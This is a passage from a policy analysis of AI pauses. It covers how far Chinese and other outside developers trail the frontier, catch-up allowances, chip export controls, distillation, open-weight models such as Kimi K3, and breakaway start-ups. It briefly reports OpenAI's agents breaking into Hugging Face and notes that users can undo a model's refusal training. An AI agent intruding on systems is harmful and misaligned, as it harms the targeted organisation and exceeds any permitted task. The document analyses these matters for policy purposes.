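- *s* is the outsiders' speed relative to the frontier's normal speed. At *s* = 1 they progress as fast as the leaders usually do, and at *s* = 0.5 half as fast.

The participants make no progress during the pause, while the outsiders make *s* months of progress every month. So

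gap after the pause = *G* − *sP*.

The outsiders need *G*/*s* months to make up *G* months of progress. This is the break-even pause, and any longer pause puts them in the lead. The table shows the results of a three-month pause for two starting gaps, Raschka's of about three months and the middle of Epoch's cybersecurity range.

| Starting gap (*G*) | Outsiders' speed (*s*) | Gap after three months | Break-even pause (*G*/*s*) |
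|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 | 1.5 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 1 | None | 3 months |
| 3 months | 1.5 | Outsiders lead by 1.5 months | 2 months |
| 6.5 months | 0.5 | 5 months | 13 months |
| 6.5 months | 1 | 3.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 6.5 months | 1.5 | 2 months | 4.3 months |

Diversion raises *s*, for instance from 1 to 1.5, and some of the extra speed can outlast the pause. In the table's last row, the leaders restart with a two-month lead. If the outsiders then progress at 1.2 times the leaders' speed, they catch up in ten months.

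The value of *s* is less certain than the gap itself. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found from METR's data that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and 5.5 months for closed ones, which implies an *s* of about 1.4. At those rates, open-weight models would close Mozilla's estimated gap of 4.4 months in less than a year, even without a pause. AISI's shrinking gap also suggests that *s* is above 1. But Epoch's average gap on general ability grew from three months in the period before October 2025 to four in early 2026, which suggests an *s* slightly below 1.

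These figures all come from a period when outsiders had new models to copy, including by distillation. A pause would give them fewer new models to copy but would increase diversion. Nobody has observed a pause long enough to show which effect is larger. The formula also treats *s* as constant, although an outsider might move quickly until it reached the paused frontier and then slow down when it had to make new advances itself.

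Participants who want to keep a margin of safety have to restart before the break-even point. If they want to stay two months ahead and outsiders move at normal speed, they can pause for four and a half months if they start 6.5 months ahead, but for only one month if they start three months ahead. Amodei has suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. Participants could stop completely for that long and keep their two-month margin only with the larger lead.

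For the leaders to stop for the extra year that Amodei hopes for and still be ahead at the end, something would have to slow the outsiders to less than 54% of the frontier's normal speed (*s* < 0.54) with the larger gap, or less than 25% (*s* < 0.25) with the smaller one.

### Three ways to treat developers who are behind

Alternatively, the leaders could offer outsiders a catch-up allowance, which is easier to accept than an immediate halt. It lets developers behind the frontier keep advancing up to the level at which the leaders have paused. This addresses Zhang Xiaorong's complaint that a slowdown would turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. A developer that accepts the allowance also accepts a limit, so it becomes a participant.

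The simplest design is a fixed capability ceiling that nobody may cross until the pause ends. Pachocki's "common limits" would work this way, although Pachocki did not present them as a concession to developers who are behind. The cap on training computation in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has a similar effect. Alaga and Schuett's scheme contains a weak version, since a developer whose models are not "similar" to the one that failed does not have to stop.

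Another design would let trailing developers advance until they were a set distance behind the leader, such as two months. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for this. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead also depends on the size of the gap, but it does not restrict their rivals.

Instead of letting outsiders catch up, a scheme could limit everyone's rate of progress equally, which would leave the gap as it was. Amodei's September plan includes such limits for companies in democracies. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, similarly proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres they can build, on the theory that self-improving AI depends on huge additions of computing power. Countries far behind could build more to serve their own populations.

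Equal limits on new construction would still change the balance between the two countries. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one. If each adds one more under the limit, the ratio falls from 9:1 to 5:1. The post does not say how the two would divide the total, and an agreement would probably depend on that.

The designs lead to different results over six months. In the table, outsiders move at the frontier's normal speed unless a rule stops them. The leaders stop completely, except under equal limits, where everyone runs at half speed.

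| Rule for outsiders | Starting 3 months behind | Starting 6.5 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Outsiders lead by 3 months | 0.5 months behind |
| Ceiling at the leaders' level | Level | 0.5 months behind |
| At least two months behind the leader | 2 months behind | 2 months behind |
| Half speed for everyone | 3 months behind | 6.5 months behind |

An outsider that starts 6.5 months behind never reaches the ceiling, so the ceiling makes no difference. A ceiling restricts an outsider only if the pause lasts longer than *G*/*s*. In a shorter pause, agreeing to a ceiling doesn't hold the outsider back or protect the leaders, though the leaders might still offer one to get inspectors into the outsider's data centres before a longer pause.

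Keeping everyone a fixed distance behind the leader would be much harder to enforce than a ceiling. The leader would have to reveal how good its unreleased models were, and the methods above disagree by more than the two-month lead the rule would protect. China would also have to agree in writing to stay in second place. With a ceiling, inspectors would only have to compare each developer's models with one fixed standard.

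Limits on speed are difficult to check for a different reason: inspectors would have to measure how fast each company was improving. A minimum interval between releases would be easy to verify from public dates, but it would not restrain research inside the company. Under equal limits, outsiders would also seem to fall further behind on a measure like Raschka's, because at half speed they would need six months to make three months' worth of normal progress, even though the gap in ability had not changed.

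### Where to set the ceiling

If the pause began because a model failed a danger test, outsiders who are allowed to reach the leaders' level will end up with a model that fails too. The ceiling therefore has to be lower, perhaps at the level of the best model that passed. Even that may not be enough, because a model with a lower general score could still have the dangerous ability. Alaga and Schuett note that new abilities can appear unpredictably as models grow. Each developer that uses an allowance would need to run the same danger tests as it catches up and stop if its model failed.

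Without that condition, the allowance increases the number of developers who can do serious harm. Suppose each developer with a dangerous model has a 2% chance per year of losing control of it or letting criminals steal it, and that these chances are independent. With three such developers, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 6%. With six, it is about 11%. To offset the added risk, the extra developers would have to offer something, such as a commitment to stop at the ceiling.

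The gap also gives defenders time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that in the months before GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws, and that they found more than 10,000 in critical software. A ceiling would not have extended that head start, because Zhipu could have kept working up to the level of Mythos Preview. It would have delayed the next, more capable generation of models from every developer that accepted it.

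### Who gains from calling a pause

Alaga and Schuett noted in 2023 that developers who are behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. They were discussing a version of their scheme in which developers hire different auditors and everyone must pause if any one auditor finds a failure. A developer who is behind could then look for an auditor with an unusually low bar for declaring a failure.

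If company D triggers a pause that has no catch-up allowance, it has to stop too, so it gains little as long as everyone obeys. If the pause instead lets companies that are behind keep working up to the leaders' level, D can catch up. The allowance is intended to make the scheme fairer, but it also gives D a reason to raise false alarms.

D would probably prefer the failing model to be someone else's, since Alaga and Schuett expect the other companies to want to restart before the one whose model failed. D could pay researchers to search a leader's products for dangerous abilities. Finding a real one would be useful whatever D's motive, so a scheme should not discourage such searches altogether.

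The decision to restart creates another conflict. Alaga and Schuett mention a vote among the participants as one option, though they think it may raise antitrust concerns. If A leads while B and C are three months behind and have an allowance, B and C can outvote A to delay the restart until they have caught up. They would have a commercial reason to call the safeguards inadequate even after A had fixed the problem.

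Leaders have the opposite temptation, because a pause that binds everyone keeps them in front, which matters most when rivals are gaining. If outsiders really move 1.4 times as fast as the frontier, they will close a three-month gap in seven and a half months unless a universal pause stops them. A leader could also time the pause to its advantage, for instance by reporting a danger just after finishing a large training run, while its rivals are halfway through theirs.

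The leader still loses a lot by calling a pause, and an allowance removes much of the remaining temptation to call one, because the leader can no longer keep its rivals where they are. A scheme's designers therefore have to decide which kind of abuse worries them more. They can limit both by giving one independent auditor the power to start and end pauses, under thresholds everyone accepted beforehand. They could also deny the allowance to any developer whose own failed test triggered the pause.

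### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty with a catch-up allowance is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries had to cut their use first. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person each year could delay the cuts for ten years and meanwhile increase their use up to that level. This fixed ceiling was well below what Americans used per person at the time.

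The grace period was not enough to bring in China and India, which both wanted help with the cost of switching to other chemicals. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay for the switch, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. An AI scheme might also have to offer outsiders more than permission to catch up, for example safety methods or cheap access to the leaders' models.

The treaty also made it costly to stay out. Members stopped buying the chemicals from non-members, later stopped selling to them, and restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that had not signed could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits anyway. A similar exception in an AI pause might suit a government that was willing to restrain its developers but did not want to join an American plan. By 2009 every member of the United Nations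 had ratified the protocol.

The Montreal Protocol worked even though a company that backed limits on CFCs had a commercial motive. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits in 1986 and was well placed to sell the substitutes. If Anthropic would profit from a slowdown, as its Chinese critics say, that is a good reason to have someone else set the rules, but a slowdown may still be necessary.

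The comparison with CFCs is weakest on the allowance. Developing countries used small amounts of CFCs, so another decade of moderate use did limited damage, and letting them catch up did not threaten American security. A Chinese developer three months behind the frontier, however, is a strategic rival, and a single dangerous model could do great harm. The grace period also ended with everyone giving up CFCs, whereas a developer that used an AI allowance to catch up would keep its new model and everything it learned from building it.

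Cheating on CFCs also leaves traces in the air, unlike a secret training run. In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

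## Whether chip and computing controls hold outsiders back

A catch-up allowance binds only the developers who accept it. If a foreign developer refuses, the participants' governments can best restrain it by limiting its access to computing power. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and only ASML builds these machines. Officials can also count chips, because they are physical objects, and the speed of each chip is known.

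The other inputs to AI development are harder to withhold from China than compute. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that China had added more than ten times as much net generating capacity as the United States in 2024 and has a deep pool of AI researchers. Chhabra thinks China lags meaningfully only on compute.

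### The rules in December 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules grade chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of just under 16,000.

For three years the government's default was to refuse a licence. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) switched to case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have limited memory speed. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer and faster Blackwell chips do not. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* lists the conditions, including proof that American customers have enough chips, independent testing in the United States, and checks on who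 will use the chips remotely.

Chinese companies may also have obtained Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026) traces this gap in the controls to May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing a worldwide licensing rule it had inherited. A year later, BIS (2026) told exporters they need a licence to supply any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever the company operates.

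Controls on chip-making equipment take longer to have an effect, because they limit how many chips China can make in future years. China cannot legally buy EUV machines. In 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for other chip-making tools to 21 more countries that are under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

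Until recently, the widest gap was in rented computing power. Export law covered the sale of a chip but not its use from a distance, so a Chinese company could train on restricted chips as long as they stayed in someone else's country. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in South-East Asia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

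- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country.
- Data centres that are networked to work as a single unit count together.
- Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a licence too, unless the buyer qualifies as American-owned.

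Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, that many chips would take five months to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than four years to perform 10²⁶. A Chinese company could serve many customers and run small experiments by renting 760 chips from each of several unconnected data centres, but the sites would count as linked if it joined them for one large training run. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may therefore train at home and serve customers from abroad (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026).

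Congress has been working on stricter rules. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The act would put control over rented chips into statute, which is harder for a later administration to undo than a regulation. By May the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill against distillation. On 3 December Congress was still weighing tighter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

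### Signs that the controls bind

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress at half its usual speed. If it now keeps pace with the frontier, the leaders could then pause for the extra year Amodei hopes for and stay ahead only if they started about six and a half months ahead.

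That forecast is for a complete cut-off, but the November rule allows rentals below the limit and licensed rentals above it. Moonshot also has a reason to make the rule sound damaging. If the company trained for twice as long between releases, each new model might improve more on the last.

Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion weights, in November but missed that date. One of the newspaper's sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. The delay began before the rule could have had much effect, so it is better evidence about distillation than about chips. Z.AI meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of the size, and says a new design lets the smaller model match models of two to three trillion weights.

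The rule has disrupted the rental market. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. Chinese executives have also said they are short of chips. According to Anthropic, an executive at one large Chinese cloud company described the impact of getting restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". Anthropic chose the quotation to support its own case, but the executive had little political reason to say it, because it contradicts Chinese state media's claim that the controls are futile.

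### Smuggling and Chinese chips

By SemiAnalysis's count, restricted Nvidia chips that together use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the controls. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

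Chinese-made chips are a smaller gap in the controls for now. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that found Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output would still hold steady if Nvidia's doubled between those years. Huawei is only one of several Chinese chipmakers, but they all face the ban on EUV machines, and China cannot yet make enough of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

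Researchers with less at stake broadly agree about the next few years. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that the American lead is unlikely to shrink much within two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production quickly. Its longer-run forecast is much less certain. Chinese chips are therefore less of a threat to a pause in 2027 than to the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues want.

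### How distillation works

Distillation lets a developer get more out of the chips it has. When the stronger model (the teacher) belongs to a rival, training the weaker one (the student) goes roughly like this:

1. The developer opens accounts with the rival, often thousands of them under false names, because the rival bans it or limits how much any one customer can take.
2. It sends the teacher a huge number of tasks, such as mathematics problems and programming jobs, and saves the answers.
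3. It discards the bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the good ones, word by word.
5. It gives the student further practice by trial and error, rewarding success, so that the student learns to solve problems it has not seen.

The student model saves computing power because it starts from worked solutions that the teacher model's developer paid to discover. It doesn't need many. Epoch AI reports that about four billion tokens (fragments of words) were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

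Small student models lose much of their teacher's ability, though. R1, which uses 37 billion weights at a time, scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. A student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distilled models can also do well on familiar tests and worse elsewhere, and they still need training by trial and error, which takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a developer's computing power go several times further, which would not make up for a tenfold disadvantage. With a fourfold saving, for example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips would perform as if it had 40% of them.

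Amodei made a similar judgement in a July post published by Anthropic. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. Distillation also depends on chips, because developers still have to train the student model, so Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to make distillation harder as well.

### Whether a pause would slow the copiers too

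If the leaders pause, outsiders who distil their models will eventually have nothing new to copy. How soon that happens depends on what the leaders do with the models they already sell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider, D, normally advances as fast as the frontier, and that 60% of its progress comes from its own work and 40% from copying. When the leaders stop training, their best public model is three months ahead of D and their best internal model is five months ahead.

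- If their public models stay on sale, D covers the first three months of the gap at its usual speed. It covers the last two at 60% of that speed, which takes another 3.3 months. It draws level after 6.3 months instead of five.
- If the leaders also close off their public models, D moves at 60% speed from the start and draws level after 8.3 months.

The second case resembles Alaga and Schuett's scheme, which restricts access to existing models similar to the one that failed. It protects the leaders better but costs them far more revenue. A company that stops releasing models but continues its research, as Anthropic may be doing, gets some of this protection without giving up any of its lead.

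Nobody knows how much of the work is copied and how much is home-grown. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it plausibly contributes a lot to Chinese models and is comparatively fixable. The newsletter *America First* argues that pacing American developers would probably slow open models from the rest of the world too. It also says American developers have adopted techniques that Chinese developers introduced, so each side copies the other.

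The best evidence that outsiders depend on copying is Z.AI's delay and how other Chinese developers responded when copying became harder. After Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down, many of them rushed to distil Google's Gemini instead, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. They evidently value the outputs of leading models enough to look for a new source. But a pause would cut them off only if every leading developer took part, because one American holdout with a good public model could supply the whole group.

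### Thresholds that wear out

Some rules limit the computation used in a training run instead of the supply of chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does this, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. These limits weaken as algorithms improve.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A limit at that level, meant to catch only the most advanced models, would already miss many of them. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in ability, but that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

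*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. Suppose that in December 2026 governments ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations because a model trained with that much computing failed a danger test. The table shows how the computing needed for the same ability falls over time, and how long an outsider would need to reach it with 760 H100s, about the most it can rent in one place without triggering the November rule.

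| Date | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 10²⁶ | 4.2 years |
| December 2027 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 8 months |
| December 2028 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6 weeks |

After two years, an outsider could build the dangerous model with less than 3% of the permitted computation. Even at the slower rate Scher and colleagues use, a threefold gain each year, the same cluster would need only five and a half months by then. Regulators could lower the limit every year to keep up, but each cut would bring more small companies and university laboratories under the controls.

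Chip controls can preserve a lead for years while everyone continues to develop AI, even as algorithms improve. If both sides adopt the same improvement, a tenfold advantage in chips remains tenfold, as Epoch AI points out. Some improvements also save more computing power in large training runs than in small ones, which favours the leaders. In a full pause, the leaders are not using their chips to advance, so their advantage no longer protects them in the same way. An outsider needs only enough computing power to reach a fixed level of ability, and that amount falls every month as algorithms improve.

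### What Anthropic and Nvidia each want

Anthropic thinks that closing the gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. It wants more money for enforcement and tighter limits on chip-making equipment, including the servicing of machines that China already has.

In Taipei in May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster, with their government's support. The argument is that Chinese developers would keep depending on American technology if they bought American chips instead.

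Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. The Chinese cloud executive who wanted American chips also dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. If that is right, selling chips to China would give its developers more computing power now without making them more dependent on American chips later. Chinese regulators' efforts in 2025 to steer companies away from Nvidia also suggest this.

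Both companies would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia loses sales when Washington restricts exports. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and rents huge numbers of chips, which become cheaper to rent when Chinese customers have to leave the market. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though the new rule may not have caused all of that fall. In the July post, Amodei denies that protecting American companies from competition was ever the goal.

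Anthropic's argument is stronger for a pause in the next year or two, since Chinese factories could not replace the lost American chips in time. Huang's warning matters more for a longer pause, because if the controls do speed up Chinese chipmaking, the United States will eventually lose the leverage it would need to keep China in compliance.

### Cloud providers as enforcers

Export controls cannot stop an American company that refuses to pause, but cloud providers might be able to. A company such as Amazon or Microsoft knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and it can cut a customer off within a day, whereas a chipmaker cannot take back a chip it has sold. Providers' terms of service could require any customer renting more than a certain number of chips for training to run the agreed danger tests and to stop training when a pause begins.

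AI companies already use their terms of service against foreign rivals. In September 2025, according to Chhabra, Anthropic barred access to Claude for companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from China or other restricted countries. The ban doesn't stop them from renting chips and training their own models. The November export rule goes further by requiring data centre operators to find out who ultimately owns their large customers. The name on the contract may not show who is really using the chips. For example, a company called Speedmatrix reportedly ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on Alibaba's behalf.

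A customer that one provider turned away could go to another, so all the large providers would have to adopt similar terms. Jointly refusing service might break antitrust law, particularly because Google and Microsoft develop models themselves and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. A government requirement would remove much of that difficulty, but cloud providers would still have little leverage over a company like xAI, which trains its models in its own data centres, and far more over a start-up that rents all its chips.

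## Open-weight models and new entrants

Cutting off a developer's chips can delay its next model, but neither that nor a pause would stop people from using a model whose weights are already public. In July 2026 Moonshot released all 2.8 trillion weights of its Kimi K3 model, along with a technical report and three of its main training tools. According to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026), anyone can download K3, modify it and run it on their own machines.

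### Why nobody can recall a published model

Anthropic disabled its closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the US government briefly imposed export controls on the company, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* notes. Moonshot could take down its own copy of K3 and ask other websites to remove theirs, but copies already downloaded would still work. A government could forbid its companies to host K3, but it would struggle to find private copies. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* concludes that downloadable weights could make an American ban nearly impossible to enforce.

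K3 is too big for a home computer. At one byte per weight, it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, or at least ten of Nvidia's B300 chips. Renting ten cost about $72 an hour in late November, so a start-up, a university laboratory or a criminal gang could afford it.

Open-weight models can also become more capable after release. Users can fine-tune them on new data, connect them to better tools or let them work longer on each problem. They can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A model might therefore pass a safety test when its weights are released, and a modified version might fail the same test months later, when no single developer could withdraw it. Anyone who tests a model before release has to estimate how dangerous other people's modifications could make it.

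Alaga and Schuett's 2023 rule against publishing frontier weights keeps participants' models under control, but it does not restrict outsiders such as Moonshot and Zhipu, which routinely publish their best models. The rule may even help these outsiders, because a business that wanted to run a frontier model on its own machines would have to get it from a developer outside the scheme.

### Kimi K3 and the July 2026 dispute

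Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights later that month. In blind comparisons, developers preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Within three days so many people had signed up that Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that given this shortage, giving the weights away could make business sense because other companies can run K3 on their own chips and spread it much further than Moonshot could alone.

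The launch revived an argument inside the US government. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that officials had considered several restrictions on Chinese models the year before. One was to put Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access without a licence. Another was to make American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked these ideas, but some of those officials had since left.

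That week Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through large-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that did this. But Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) notes that the administration still defended open-weight models in general, and that Kratsios described legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation.

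On 24 July, technology companies responded with a joint open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Nvidia, Meta and Amazon signed it, and by 3 August it had more than 270 signatories. The companies also defended distillation as a normal technique, which surprised Willison (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

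Google and OpenAI held back at first but signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. OpenAI's signature was a little awkward because days earlier Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks and others accused it of using safety to defend its business. Amodei replied in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July, the day K3's weights were released. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He conceded that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition, but said it would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

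Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will overtake the United States in AI. Open weights are irrelevant to that fear, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. Misuse by criminals and terrorists is a secondary concern for him, and he thinks open weights may carry more risk of it than closed ones. He did not accept the signatories' claim that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers.

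Instead of a ban, he proposed three measures:

- **Chip controls.** These were the restrictions on China that he repeated in his September plan.
- **Action on distillation.** Governments should deter the industrial-scale copying of American models. Anthropic had complained to the Senate in June that Alibaba was responsible for "the largest known distillation attack" on it, according to Quartz.
- **Mandatory testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

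The first two measures could delay Moonshot's next model. Only testing addresses the permanence of publication, because it comes at the last moment when anyone can still keep the weights private. Amodei would let a developer publish a frontier model that passed, whereas Alaga and Schuett would not. Chinese developers might find Amodei's version easier to accept, but it relies much more on testers noticing what a modified model could do.

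It also relies on Chinese cooperation, because American law does not apply to Moonshot. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons, since they would endanger China too.

In August the White House completed a framework under which companies can volunteer closed models for government review. The framework excludes open models, and Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

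### The case for open weights

Defenders argue that open weights keep AI from belonging to a few companies. A business that can download a good model does not have to pay whatever the leading developers charge, and a start-up can build a product without training a model from scratch. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, told Bloomberg Television that a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". Competition would matter even more during a pause, because the paused companies would have withdrawn some of their models and the remaining suppliers could raise prices.

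Companies also benefit from not depending on a few suppliers. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its customers lost access to both models through no fault of their own. Companies running K3 on their own machines don't face this risk. An evaluation-triggered pause would deliberately cut customers off in the same way, so the more seriously companies take the prospect of a pause, the more reason they have to keep a model that nobody else can switch off.

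One good recent example supports the security argument for open-weight models. Hugging Face used Zhipu's open-weight GLM 5.2 to defend itself after OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). The signatories of the July letter argue more generally that outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can examine, much as programmers find bugs in open-source software.

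The comparison with open-source software has two weaknesses. When someone fixes a bug in a web browser, users install the new version because it protects them, but someone who wants a model to help with a cyberattack has no reason to install a safer version. The signatories acknowledge that modified copies are "difficult to trace or reverse". Researchers also see less of an open-weight model than of open-source software. Brookings explains that an open-weight model is released without the methods that produced its weights, while a fully open-source model includes its training code and information about its training data.

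Whether defenders gain more than attackers probably depends on the kind of attack. A company can repair a software flaw within days of finding it. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, and that vaccines and other defences would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the production of Covid vaccines.

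The defenders' arguments are strong for models without dangerous capabilities, and Amodei accepts most of them for such models. They are much weaker for a model that has failed a danger test, because more competition would then mean more organisations running a model that can do serious harm. The signatories also have their own interests. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open-weight models could increase sales of chips from companies like Nvidia.

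Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, goes further than the July letter and proposes a law requiring open weights for any model a company offers to the public. Gold thinks this would slow frontier development. Presumably companies would spend less on models that rivals could copy on the day of release. But the law would not cover internal models, so developers could keep their best ones to themselves, as Anthropic is already doing. The law would also rule out an evaluation-triggered pause like Alaga and Schuett's, because developers could not restrict access to a model after releasing it.

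### How quickly new companies appear

A company founded after a pause has begun can also be outside it, and the people most able to start one already work for the participants. People who left established AI developers founded several well-known start-ups.

| Company | Where its founders had worked | Early progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Google DeepMind and Meta | Published an open-weight model about five months after its founding in April 2023 |
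| xAI | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others, besides Musk's own companies | Announced its first chatbot eight months after its founding in March 2023 |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI, in Sutskever's case | Raised $1 billion within four months of Sutskever's departure in May 2024 |
| Thinking Machines | OpenAI, in the case of its chief executive, Mira Murati | Raised $2 billion within ten months of Murati's departure in September 2024 |

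Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 (The Singju Post, 2025) before leaving to co-found Anthropic, a rival.

The founders in the table needed only months to raise money or produce a first model, but matching the best models took much longer, roughly three years for Anthropic and a little over two for xAI. A three-month pause would end long before a company starting from nothing became dangerous.

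Open weights can remove most of that delay. A start-up that downloads a model three months behind the frontier starts three months behind, although it still needs enough chips and skill to improve the model. In October 2025, Thinking Machines launched its first product, Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune published models, including Alibaba's Qwen.

### A breakaway during a pause

Suppose company A's model fails a danger test and A stops training. Five of A's senior researchers do not want to wait, so they leave and found an American start-up, E.

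1. **Leaving.** Californian law makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable. A's confidentiality agreements still protect its trade secrets, but not the researchers' general skill.
2. **Raising money.** E's founders tell investors that the leading companies have stopped and that there has never been a better time to catch up. They raise $2 billion.
3. **Training.** E downloads the best open-weight model, rents several thousand chips and starts improving it.
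4. **Release.** E's model acquires the ability that made A's model fail. E sells access to it or publishes the weights.
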